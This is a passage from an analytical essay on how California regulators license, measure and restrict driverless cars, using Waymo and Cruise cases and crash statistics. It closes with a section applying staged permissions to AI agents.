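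In its application for the 18 counties, Waymo called its technology "highly transferable to new environments" and promised a thorough validation before driverless operation in any new area. Both the claim and the promise are reasonable. A pedestrian stepping off a curb in San Diego poses much the same problem as one in San Francisco, and a company that had to ignore what it had learned would waste a lot of time. Favarò and colleagues likewise use data from earlier releases where it is still relevant, but treat each city as a source of new uncertainty.

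Results from Atlanta give the claim some support. After more than 5.4 million driverless miles in the city, Waymo found that it had far fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had. Evidence of this kind can confirm a decision to expand but can't justify one in advance, because it is collected after the expansion.

The blackout is a counterexample because it happened in a city where Waymo's cars had driven for years. A rare event, combined with a much larger fleet, caught the company unprepared. Before December 20, miles driven in San Francisco would have provided little evidence about that risk in San Diego.

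Very little of the new material the CPUC required from Waymo concerned driving in the new counties. Waymo submitted a revised passenger plan, information about a new vehicle, and answers about children and disruptions. It did not have to complete another 30 days of operation.

The DMV's 2026 rules would require more for the same expansion today, including an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain. An even spread over 18 counties would be less than 1,400 miles in each. The DMV does not require an even spread, so a company could do most of its testing in two or three cities and very little in the others.

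The best local evidence is probably the internal comparison Waymo makes in each city before the specialist leaves the car. Waymo's November 2025 announcement of the five cities included neither the baseline nor the results. The DMV could ask for both in the safety case. It could also approve a large territory in principle but require local results before driverless service starts in each part of it. Waymo says it already does this validation, so the extra work would mainly be sharing it with the DMV.

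## What evidence the steps rest on

Suppose Larkspur's ten hatchbacks complete their first 50,000 test miles in Sacramento without a crash, with a safety driver in each car. The company can then apply to remove the drivers. The DMV will also read its safety case, but the crash-free mileage is the easiest part of the application to understand, and it is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### What 50,000 clean miles rule out

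A fleet that hasn't crashed yet may have a high crash rate and have been lucky. If crashes happen independently, at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches about 3, so after *n* miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/*n*.

For Larkspur, 3/50,000 is about one crash every 16,700 miles. The clean record makes any higher rate unlikely, but the true rate could still be close to that. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year and crashes at that rate has a crash about every 17 months.

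*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organization RAND, uses an equivalent formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as American drivers. The human rates below come from that report. "Clean" means free of the event in that row.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to rule out a higher rate | Rate that 50,000 clean miles leave open |
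|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 32 times the human rate |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 78 times the human rate |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 5,500 times the human rate |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That distance is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

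The formula also assumes that all the miles are alike and that the system stays the same. Larkspur has probably updated its software several times during those miles. More importantly, a trained person was watching throughout and may have prevented crashes, so the record reflects the performance of the car and the safety driver together.

Companies can partly correct for this by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes such simulated collisions in its analysis of 6.1 million miles with trained operators, 122 times as far as Larkspur has driven. Waymo considered that distance enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions, which are much more common than severe ones.

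The DMV's minimum is more useful for finding common faults. Any problem that occurs at least once every 16,700 miles on average has at least a 95% chance of turning up during the test. If Larkspur's cars often misread a certain kind of junction, its safety drivers will very likely find out. The miles also give the company practice on local roads and give the DMV a record to question. A company isn't ready to apply until it has driven that far, and its cars may still be dangerous when it has.

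In testimony on automated vehicles, RAND argued that a road test could show that a car has basic driving skills but not how safely it drives.

### Disengagement reports

For years, the best-known figures on California's test cars were the companies' annual counts of disengagements. A company had to report one when the system switched off after detecting a failure, or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. But *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing automated-vehicle data with the public, points out that the DMV never defined "safe operation" or how quickly a takeover had to happen to be "immediate".

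Disengagements have a statistical advantage over crashes because they happen more often. The lowest rate any manufacturer achieved in California in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). At that rate, Larkspur would have about four in 50,000 miles. At the human rate of reported crashes, it would have to drive 500,000 miles to expect one crash.

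*Safety Case Templates* considers whether a regulator could set a maximum disengagement rate in proportion to the human crash rate. It concludes that the idea seems feasible but lists several problems with the data. The disengagement reports did not record the type of road, companies changed their technology even within a year, and a company could change the threshold at which its system disengaged.

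The changing threshold seems to me the most serious problem.

A cautious company tells its test drivers to take over at the first doubt, so it reports many disengagements. A company can lower its count by telling drivers to wait. If the DMV rewarded low counts, it would discourage the takeovers that keep testing safe.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies tested different vehicles on different routes, and that the reports left out private roads, simulation and driving in other states. The DMV did not present the reports as a comparison between companies. The reports work better for tracking one company over time, especially if a reviewer can check the full logs for recurring causes.

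### The measures California added in 2026

The California DMV has replaced the disengagement count with measures of system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard braking. It also requires data on miles traveled. Because the measures changed, the new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones.

Counting only system failures excludes routine takeovers, but a car can also drive badly when nothing has malfunctioned. If a test driver takes over because the car misjudged a cyclist, Larkspur might not count the takeover.

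Hard braking is common enough to measure quickly. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a company needs about 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20%. If Larkspur's cars braked hard once every 500 miles, they would reach that number in 48,000 miles, slightly fewer than the DMV requires. The rate is hard to interpret, because a car that brakes hard for a child in the road has done the right thing, and a car that never detects the child doesn't brake at all. The measure also leaves out roads with speed limits below 35 miles per hour, where a city taxi may do much of its driving.

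The DMV's new count of immobilizations comes closest to measuring the blocked streets that San Francisco complained about, but it includes only cars that cannot continue. It would have missed more than 1,500 of the long stops that Waymo's fleet made during the December 2025 blackout, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. Some of them, however, were only waiting in traffic.

The other figures are useful only alongside the mileage. If a fleet doubles its driving and its immobilizations rise by half, the rate per mile has fallen by a quarter even though the count has risen. But a single mileage total for all driving cannot show whether the cars do worse on freeways or at night.

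### Crash rates against human drivers

NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Lin and colleagues list several reasons not to rank companies by these reports. The first version of a report may be incomplete or unverified, several reports may describe one crash, and the reports don't include the miles driven. Many of the crashes are also trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

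Crash rates per mile can differ greatly between companies. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco, using about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. Waymo's rate was below that of human ride-hailing drivers, while Cruise's was well above it. Both companies held driverless permits, so the permit alone was a poor guide to how often a company's cars crashed.

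The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues compared its first 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. They extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

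*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) supports that pattern with a different method. It compares the mix of crash types among all companies that report to NHTSA with the mix among human drivers, so it doesn't depend on mileage data. Without that data, it cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

Waymo's *From the road*, published in June 2026, covered more than 220 million driverless miles through the end of March. In September, Waymo extended the comparison through June, to 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

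| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. The bottom row works out to about 3 crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58.

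The benefit varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Head-on crashes that set off an airbag were too rare for a firm conclusion, with 9 against an expected 13.

The percentages also vary by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. Most of that gap comes from the human benchmark, which is 2.49 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate is similar in the two cities.

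### How the human benchmark is matched

Waymo knows how often its cars crash. The crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish because people don't report every crash, as Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* explains.

The researchers start with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They then limit the data to passenger vehicles and the types of road being compared, which exclude freeways.

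They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver involves only one from Waymo's. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower figure would make them look about 70% worse than they are. Using the higher figure, Larkspur's 50,000 miles without a crash can't rule out a rate 18 times the human one, compared with 32 times using the lower figure.

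The next adjustment is for location within a city. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do half of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4, the rate human drivers would have if they also did half of their driving there. The researchers make this correction using Waymo's actual mileage in each area.

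Finally, they raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The researchers make no such adjustment for airbags or serious injuries, which probably favors the human drivers in the comparison.

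Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the comparison with human drivers still cannot account for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

### Criticisms of the comparison

Waymo's researchers did much of this work, and the company benefits from good results. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator has the most complete data but also an interest in the outcome. They do not reject such studies, but they ask for transparent methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

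Waymo replies that the methods have passed peer review, that the law requires it to report the crashes, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Waymo manipulated the calculation. But outsiders still depend on the company for most of the mileage data, and a company with a worse record can choose not to publish a comparison.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, which would be enough only if the fleet had no deaths. Waymo also cites simulations of its system in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the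 other driver. This is encouraging, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. That is reasonable, but it means the public figures show only that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver. The company's internal tests compare its cars with an attentive driver, which is a stricter standard.

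Analysts have also pointed out that the cars stick to urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. An 82% reduction on city streets is therefore weak evidence for a permit to drive at 65 miles per hour.

The results also combine every software version since the service began. Waymo says that splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group to analyze. Having too few crashes is less of a problem for a large fleet than it used to be. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would normally have about 3 injury crashes, while a fleet that drove like the average human would have about 15. If a new version drove only as well as the average human and ran on every car, Waymo should notice within a week or two. Larkspur has ten cars and would need years to detect the same change.

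This is a problem for any permit system. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) pointed out that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until many driverless cars are on the road. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that could adapt as the technology developed, which is a strong argument for letting a fleet grow in steps.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a second comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the party they hold responsible. These claims reflect fault better than crash counts, which include every crash no matter who caused it.

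The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers from the same zip codes, and no bodily-injury claims. With no injury claims over that distance, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 0.8 per million miles.

The second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims, so newer cars explain very little of its advantage.

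Claims data have gaps too, because some injured people never file a claim and others file months later. Waymo also took part in both studies, so they are not fully independent. But insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, which gives them a reason to be careful that a robotaxi company doesn't have. They also have to decide how far an old record applies in a new place. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses how to price liability when a fleet's operating domain changes.

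### Faults that a good average hides

A fleet can have an excellent crash rate and still handle one situation badly. Suppose a robotaxi comes across a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in twenty of them, and injures a child in one of every 500 illegal passes.

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would then pass 20 school buses illegally every week and injure a child about every 25 weeks. Passes that hurt no one wouldn't affect its injury rate, and the injuries would raise it by only 0.01 per million miles. If Waymo's rate rose from 0.67 to 0.68, it would still be 82% below the human benchmark.

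Waymo's record includes real cases of this kind. In Austin, its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and no crashes with serious injuries, but they also illegally passed stopped school buses there. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it could not have revealed the cars' bad driving in freeway construction zones. It also leaves out incidents in which the cars blocked fire engines, because it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car.

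A regulator needs to count failures per encounter instead of per mile to find such faults. In the school-bus example, Larkspur would meet about five stopped buses in 50,000 miles. If it handled all five correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take about 60 encounters without a failure, or 600,000 miles of ordinary driving. Larkspur could stage the same 60 encounters on a test track in a few days, although staged buses would be less varied than real ones.

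Traffic violations can also expose a fault before anyone is hurt. The California DMV's 2026 rules let police send a company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation, but only if an officer learns of the violation. None of the DMV's new measures shows how many school buses, construction zones or dark traffic lights a fleet has encountered. The DMV could ask for those counts in the safety case, along with how often the cars responded correctly.

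## How permission is narrowed or withdrawn

No company can drive enough test miles to find every rare fault, so some faults will appear only after the California DMV has approved the cars. Under its 2018 rules, the DMV's only formal responses were to suspend or revoke a company's permit. By June 2026 it had acted against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

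In a smaller case, a rounding error shut down the driving system in one of Pony.ai's test cars in October 2021, and the car hit a center divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew the company's permit. In late 2022 it let Pony.ai test again, on the condition that the company put a safety driver back in the car.

The April 2026 rules let the DMV withdraw permission in smaller parts. It did so that November, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways but still allowed them on city streets.

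### The tools, from mildest to strongest

| Tool | Who uses it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | DMV | Explain an incident and provide data, video and the software version |
| Notice of noncompliance | Police | Pass the alleged traffic violation on to the DMV |
| Emergency geofencing | Emergency officials | Direct its cars to leave or avoid an area |
| Operational restriction | DMV | Run fewer cars, keep to a smaller area or shorter hours, avoid certain roads or weather, or put a person back in the car |
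| Suspension | DMV | Stop the driving that the permit allowed until the DMV is satisfied |
| Revocation | DMV | Give up the permit |
| Federal recall | The company or NHTSA | Fix the defect in every affected vehicle in the country |

The California DMV can question a company after any credible report, including a video on social media. It can also request information on every incident of the same kind, which matters because one video can't show how often a fault occurs. A company that doesn't answer can lose its permit.

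Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or hands it to the company's representative, so the DMV may never learn of it if the company fails to forward it. The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver who collected enough tickets would lose their license. The California State Assembly said it was unclear what the DMV would do with a notice.

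Emergency officials, including dispatchers, can keep a fleet out of an area for as long as they specify, without showing that the cars did anything wrong. Dispatchers had no such power during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. They called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes.

The California DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit. It can act immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information or deployed a function it never disclosed, if the driving system has an open federal recall, or if the driving poses an imminent hazard.

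A federal recall is last in the table because it applies in every state, but it can be mild. Waymo owns its cars and can fix many faults with a software update, sometimes before it files the recall. The company must send the DMV a copy of its defect report the same day it files the report with NHTSA.

### What counts as an imminent hazard

The California DMV defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition that presents "a substantial likelihood" that someone may suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury may get worse, if driving continues until an investigation is complete. The DMV can therefore act before anyone gets hurt and before it knows the cause.

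The DMV has to establish the hazard. A company that disagrees has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime, and the DMV conducts the hearing itself, as it does when it refuses an application.

After that, the company has to submit data describing how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the California DMV must lift the restriction once the agency is satisfied that the problem is solved. The same test applies to suspended and revoked deployment permits, so revocation is not necessarily permanent.

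The rules don't specify how much evidence a company needs to get a restriction lifted. Larkspur would need 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case to add freeways to its permit for the first time, but if the DMV removed them after a series of errors, it could get them back without driving any set number of miles. This flexibility suits a small fault that a company can fix in a day, but after a serious fault, getting the permission back depends entirely on the DMV's judgment of what counts as fixed.

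### Cruise in 2023

In August 2023, days after the CPUC voted to let Cruise expand, its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV did not want to take all of Cruise's cars off the road, so it arranged for the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. The maneuver was supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but the system had not detected that she was underneath.

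Cruise met with DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on October 13. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The employees had not described the dragging aloud.

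On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. It had concluded that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

The second finding probably did more lasting damage. A company can correct a bad maneuver with new software, but the DMV depends on companies for most of what it knows about their cars. If it can't trust a company's account of a crash, it has little reason to believe the company when it says the problem is fixed.

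The financial penalties came later and were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC, and $1.5 million to NHTSA for crash reports that left out the dragging. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, concerned what Cruise had told regulators, not the driving itself.

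Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver in California. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension was only one reason Cruise closed, but by then the company had gone more than a year without revenue from driverless rides.

### Waymo's first freeway pause in 2026

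On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. A company committee that monitors cars in service began reviewing the incidents on April 20. It limited freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learned of planned closures and responded to them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote.

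These measures did not prevent a similar error in the San Francisco Bay Area. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The system had failed to recognize the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later. NHTSA received the first version of the report on June 17. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which used the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system and could drive on freeways without a driver.

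The new software was better at recognizing construction zones and gave them priority over other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be inside one. Waymo also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The company began installing the update on June 16, began returning to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29. Maxwell reported that the pause lasted until late July, so the return was probably gradual.

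### The November restriction

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day on Highway 280, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars conducting a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that slows everyone behind it. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, and a video of the incident spread on social media.

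The DMV's restriction took effect on November 11. A spokesperson said the cars posed an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, according to a company statement in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), but the DMV didn't have to wait for a collision or injury before acting. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quoted the department as saying that the new incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May 18 incidents.

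Waymo may no longer operate or test driverless cars on any California freeway, which limits both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. It can still run driverless service on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. In effect, Waymo has moved back one step, but only on freeways. A suspension like Cruise's would have stopped all of its driverless rides in the state.

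By November 17 Waymo had also stopped using freeways elsewhere. Its cars had been allowed on them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Two recalls followed on November 19. One concerns closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed that problem before it filed the recall, but at the end of November it was still working on the closed-lane problem. For now, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways.

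Each of the November recalls covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the driving system. The June filing covered 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth generation. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that mistakenly gave the June figure for the November recalls.

Earlier in the year, Waymo had used the same kind of temporary remedy in a recall over flooded roads. While it worked on a permanent fix, it tightened its own weather limits and updated its maps. Every affected car had these changes by April 20, according to NHTSA.

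The DMV could have imposed a broader restriction in November. Its rules allow it to immediately suspend permission for any vehicle with an open recall of its driving system, and the closed-lane recall appears to cover Waymo's entire driverless fleet. But suspending the whole fleet would have stopped driverless rides across California because of a fault found on freeways. The narrower restriction dealt with the danger and left the rest of the service running.

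### The school-bus recall

Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo also wrote, explains why. Waymo had designed its system to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no such trouble until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

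Waymo introduced the release widely in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known incident on September 22, and in October its engineers noticed such incidents becoming more common and found the cause. The company installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

On November 6, 2026, almost a year after the last car had received the fix, NHTSA opened a query into whether it had worked.

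The case shows what can go wrong when software updates don't need the DMV's approval, although a reviewer would have had trouble spotting the problem from a description of the update. Requiring Waymo to rerun a set of school-bus tests before every release might have caught it.

### How long it took to respond

| Case | First known incident | First response | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's pedestrian crash | October 2, 2023 | The DMV suspends two permits on October 24, 2023. | 22 |
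| School buses | September 22, 2025 | Waymo begins installing a fix on November 5, 2025. | 44 |
| Freeway construction, spring | April 11, 2026 | Waymo begins its review on April 20, 2026, and then limits freeway driving. | At least 9 |
| Closed freeway lanes, fall | October 1, 2026 | The DMV's restriction takes effect on November 11, 2026. | 41 |

The last row starts with the earliest incident in the recall, not the first one the DMV knew about. The DMV imposed the restriction only six days after three cars had entered the closure near Burlingame. In its public statements about the restriction, the DMV named the incidents of May 18, November 5 and November 6. The recall lists at least four others from the weeks before, although some may have happened outside California.

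The three incidents on November 9 are harder to explain. Waymo had restricted freeway driving within a day of the May incidents, but its cars were still entering closed lanes four days after Burlingame. Either Waymo responded more slowly this time or its first response was too narrow.

Waymo's fleet is large enough to encounter a rare fault within days, and the company can send a repair to every car within weeks. But a bad update also reaches every car, and the cars keep encountering school buses and construction crews while engineers look for the cause of a fault.

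### Who held the evidence

Cruise and Waymo each had most of the evidence in their own cases. Cruise had the video of its crash. Waymo's recall reports contain the most detailed public explanation of what its software did, and no outsider watching from the street could have worked out that a car passed a school bus as a courtesy.

Waymo's reports are fairly candid. The first school-bus incident they describe had led to no citation, so Waymo could have left it out with little risk of anyone noticing. Companies have a strong reason to be open, as the Cruise case shows, because misrepresenting safety information is enough for an immediate suspension.

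However, disclosure that depends on a recall still comes late. Waymo limited its freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents in April, four weeks before its cars made a similar mistake in the Bay Area. It didn't decide on a recall until June 8, so the DMV's right to a same-day copy of the defect report didn't help in April. The DMV could require companies to tell it promptly whenever they restrict their own cars for safety reasons, including in other states. With such a rule, the DMV could have asked about California's construction zones before May 18. The reporting burden would need to be light, or companies might hesitate to restrict their cars.

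Outsiders also found some of the problems. Police issued citations over the school buses, and another driver filmed the traffic break. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV had learned of stalled cars only through social media and news reports. The 2026 rules give the department more power to demand information, but it still has to learn of a problem before it can ask about it.

### Whether a repair lasts

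Waymo reported at least 13 construction-zone incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. After the June repair, it reported 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the recalls describe the fault differently and the November recall includes a newer driving system. The fleet had also grown, so the error may have become rarer per mile, but the repair did not eliminate it.

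The repair may have handled the closures that Waymo had studied but not others, or a later update may have undone part of it. The newer driving system may also have introduced a new fault. Each problem would need a different fix, so the DMV needs to know what went wrong before it lets the cars back on freeways.

It also needs a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly. By the 3/*n* rule, Waymo's cars would have to handle 3,000 closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. A few weeks without an incident would be weak evidence if the fleet had encountered only a hundred closures in that time.

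The November restriction still lets Waymo collect this evidence, since its cars can drive past real construction zones with a specialist ready to take over. The DMV could then allow a small number of driverless cars on freeways, perhaps only when crews are not working, before it restores full access. Its rules let it restrict fleet size, road type and hours, so it could lift those limits in stages. That would be slower than restoring full access at once, but Waymo's cars returned to freeways in the summer and were entering closed lanes again by October.

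### What happened in Arizona and Texas

The first construction incidents in Waymo's June report happened in Arizona, but the report describes only the company's response. In November, Waymo also took its cars off the freeways in Phoenix and Austin. The Associated Press attributed that pause to Waymo and mentioned no order from Arizona or Texas. In 2023, Cruise also paused its driverless cars nationwide, including in those two states, two days after California suspended its permits.

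California's decisions had effects well outside the state. A company that kept driving in Phoenix after California had called the same behavior an imminent hazard would find that choice very hard to defend if somebody got hurt. But Waymo can resume freeway driving in either state whenever it chooses, without first showing the state that the repair works.

This informal protection also depends on a company having driverless cars in California. If Tesla's cars began driving into construction zones in Austin, the California DMV would have no driverless permit to restrict, so there would be no order to prompt a wider pause. Texas would have to rely on its own, slower suspension procedure, unless NHTSA or Tesla acted first.

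## Defining what an AI agent may do, and widening it in steps

Suppose Larkspur, which now runs several hundred cars, wants an AI agent to handle passengers' refund requests. Its managers face many of the decisions that the California DMV faced about Larkspur's cars. They have to choose which requests the agent may handle, whether a person approves each refund, whom the agent can ask for help, and what happens if it has to stop halfway. The main difference is that Larkspur would be giving permission to its own system.

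*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) proposes reducing human involvement only as confidence in an agent grows, and cites the progression from cruise control to driverless cars as a precedent. That progression moves up the SAE levels of driving automation. California's permits are a closer model for agents, because they widen what a company may do with a system that stays at Level 4.

| Vehicles | AI agents | How well they match |
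|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The types of task, tools, accounts, data and spending that the agent may use | Well for access and money, poorly for the content of a task |
| Safety driver | A person who approves each action | Partly. An approver decides before the action, while a safety driver steps in during it. |
| Remote assistant | A person the agent can ask | Well, except that the answer can widen the agent's access |
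| Minimal risk condition | A state in which the agent can stop partway without causing harm | Depends on the task |
| Fleet size | The number of actions that all copies of the agent may take in a day | Well |

### The agent's operating domain

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies that use agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends mainly on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. California makes a similar distinction for cars, treating the streets where a car may drive separately from whether it needs a safety driver.

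An agent that may read every file in a company but change none of them has a small action space, even if it is highly autonomous. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) includes this combination among its example designs and argues that the more autonomy an agent has, the fewer kinds of action a company can reasonably allow it.

An agent's domain should also depend on whether people can undo its actions, a question that hardly arises with cars. IMDA points out that an agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked for the wrong day but can't take back an email to someone outside the company. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds customers, jurisdiction and the consequences of failure to the factors that define a domain. An agent that explains savings accounts to bank staff would therefore need a new assessment before it explained them to the public.

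Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort an agent's actions into three tiers: those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. Their example is a system that prepares hospital patients to go home. It may read charts and compare medication lists by itself, and it drafts discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign a discharge order.

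Dayos, a Singapore software company, used similar tiers when it assigned its internal IT requests to an agent, according to an IMDA case study. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent now handles password resets and other simple requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

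### From approving to watching

A person who approves an agent's actions has more control than a safety driver, because the agent cannot act until they agree. They also have time to think, unlike a safety driver whose car is heading toward a pedestrian.

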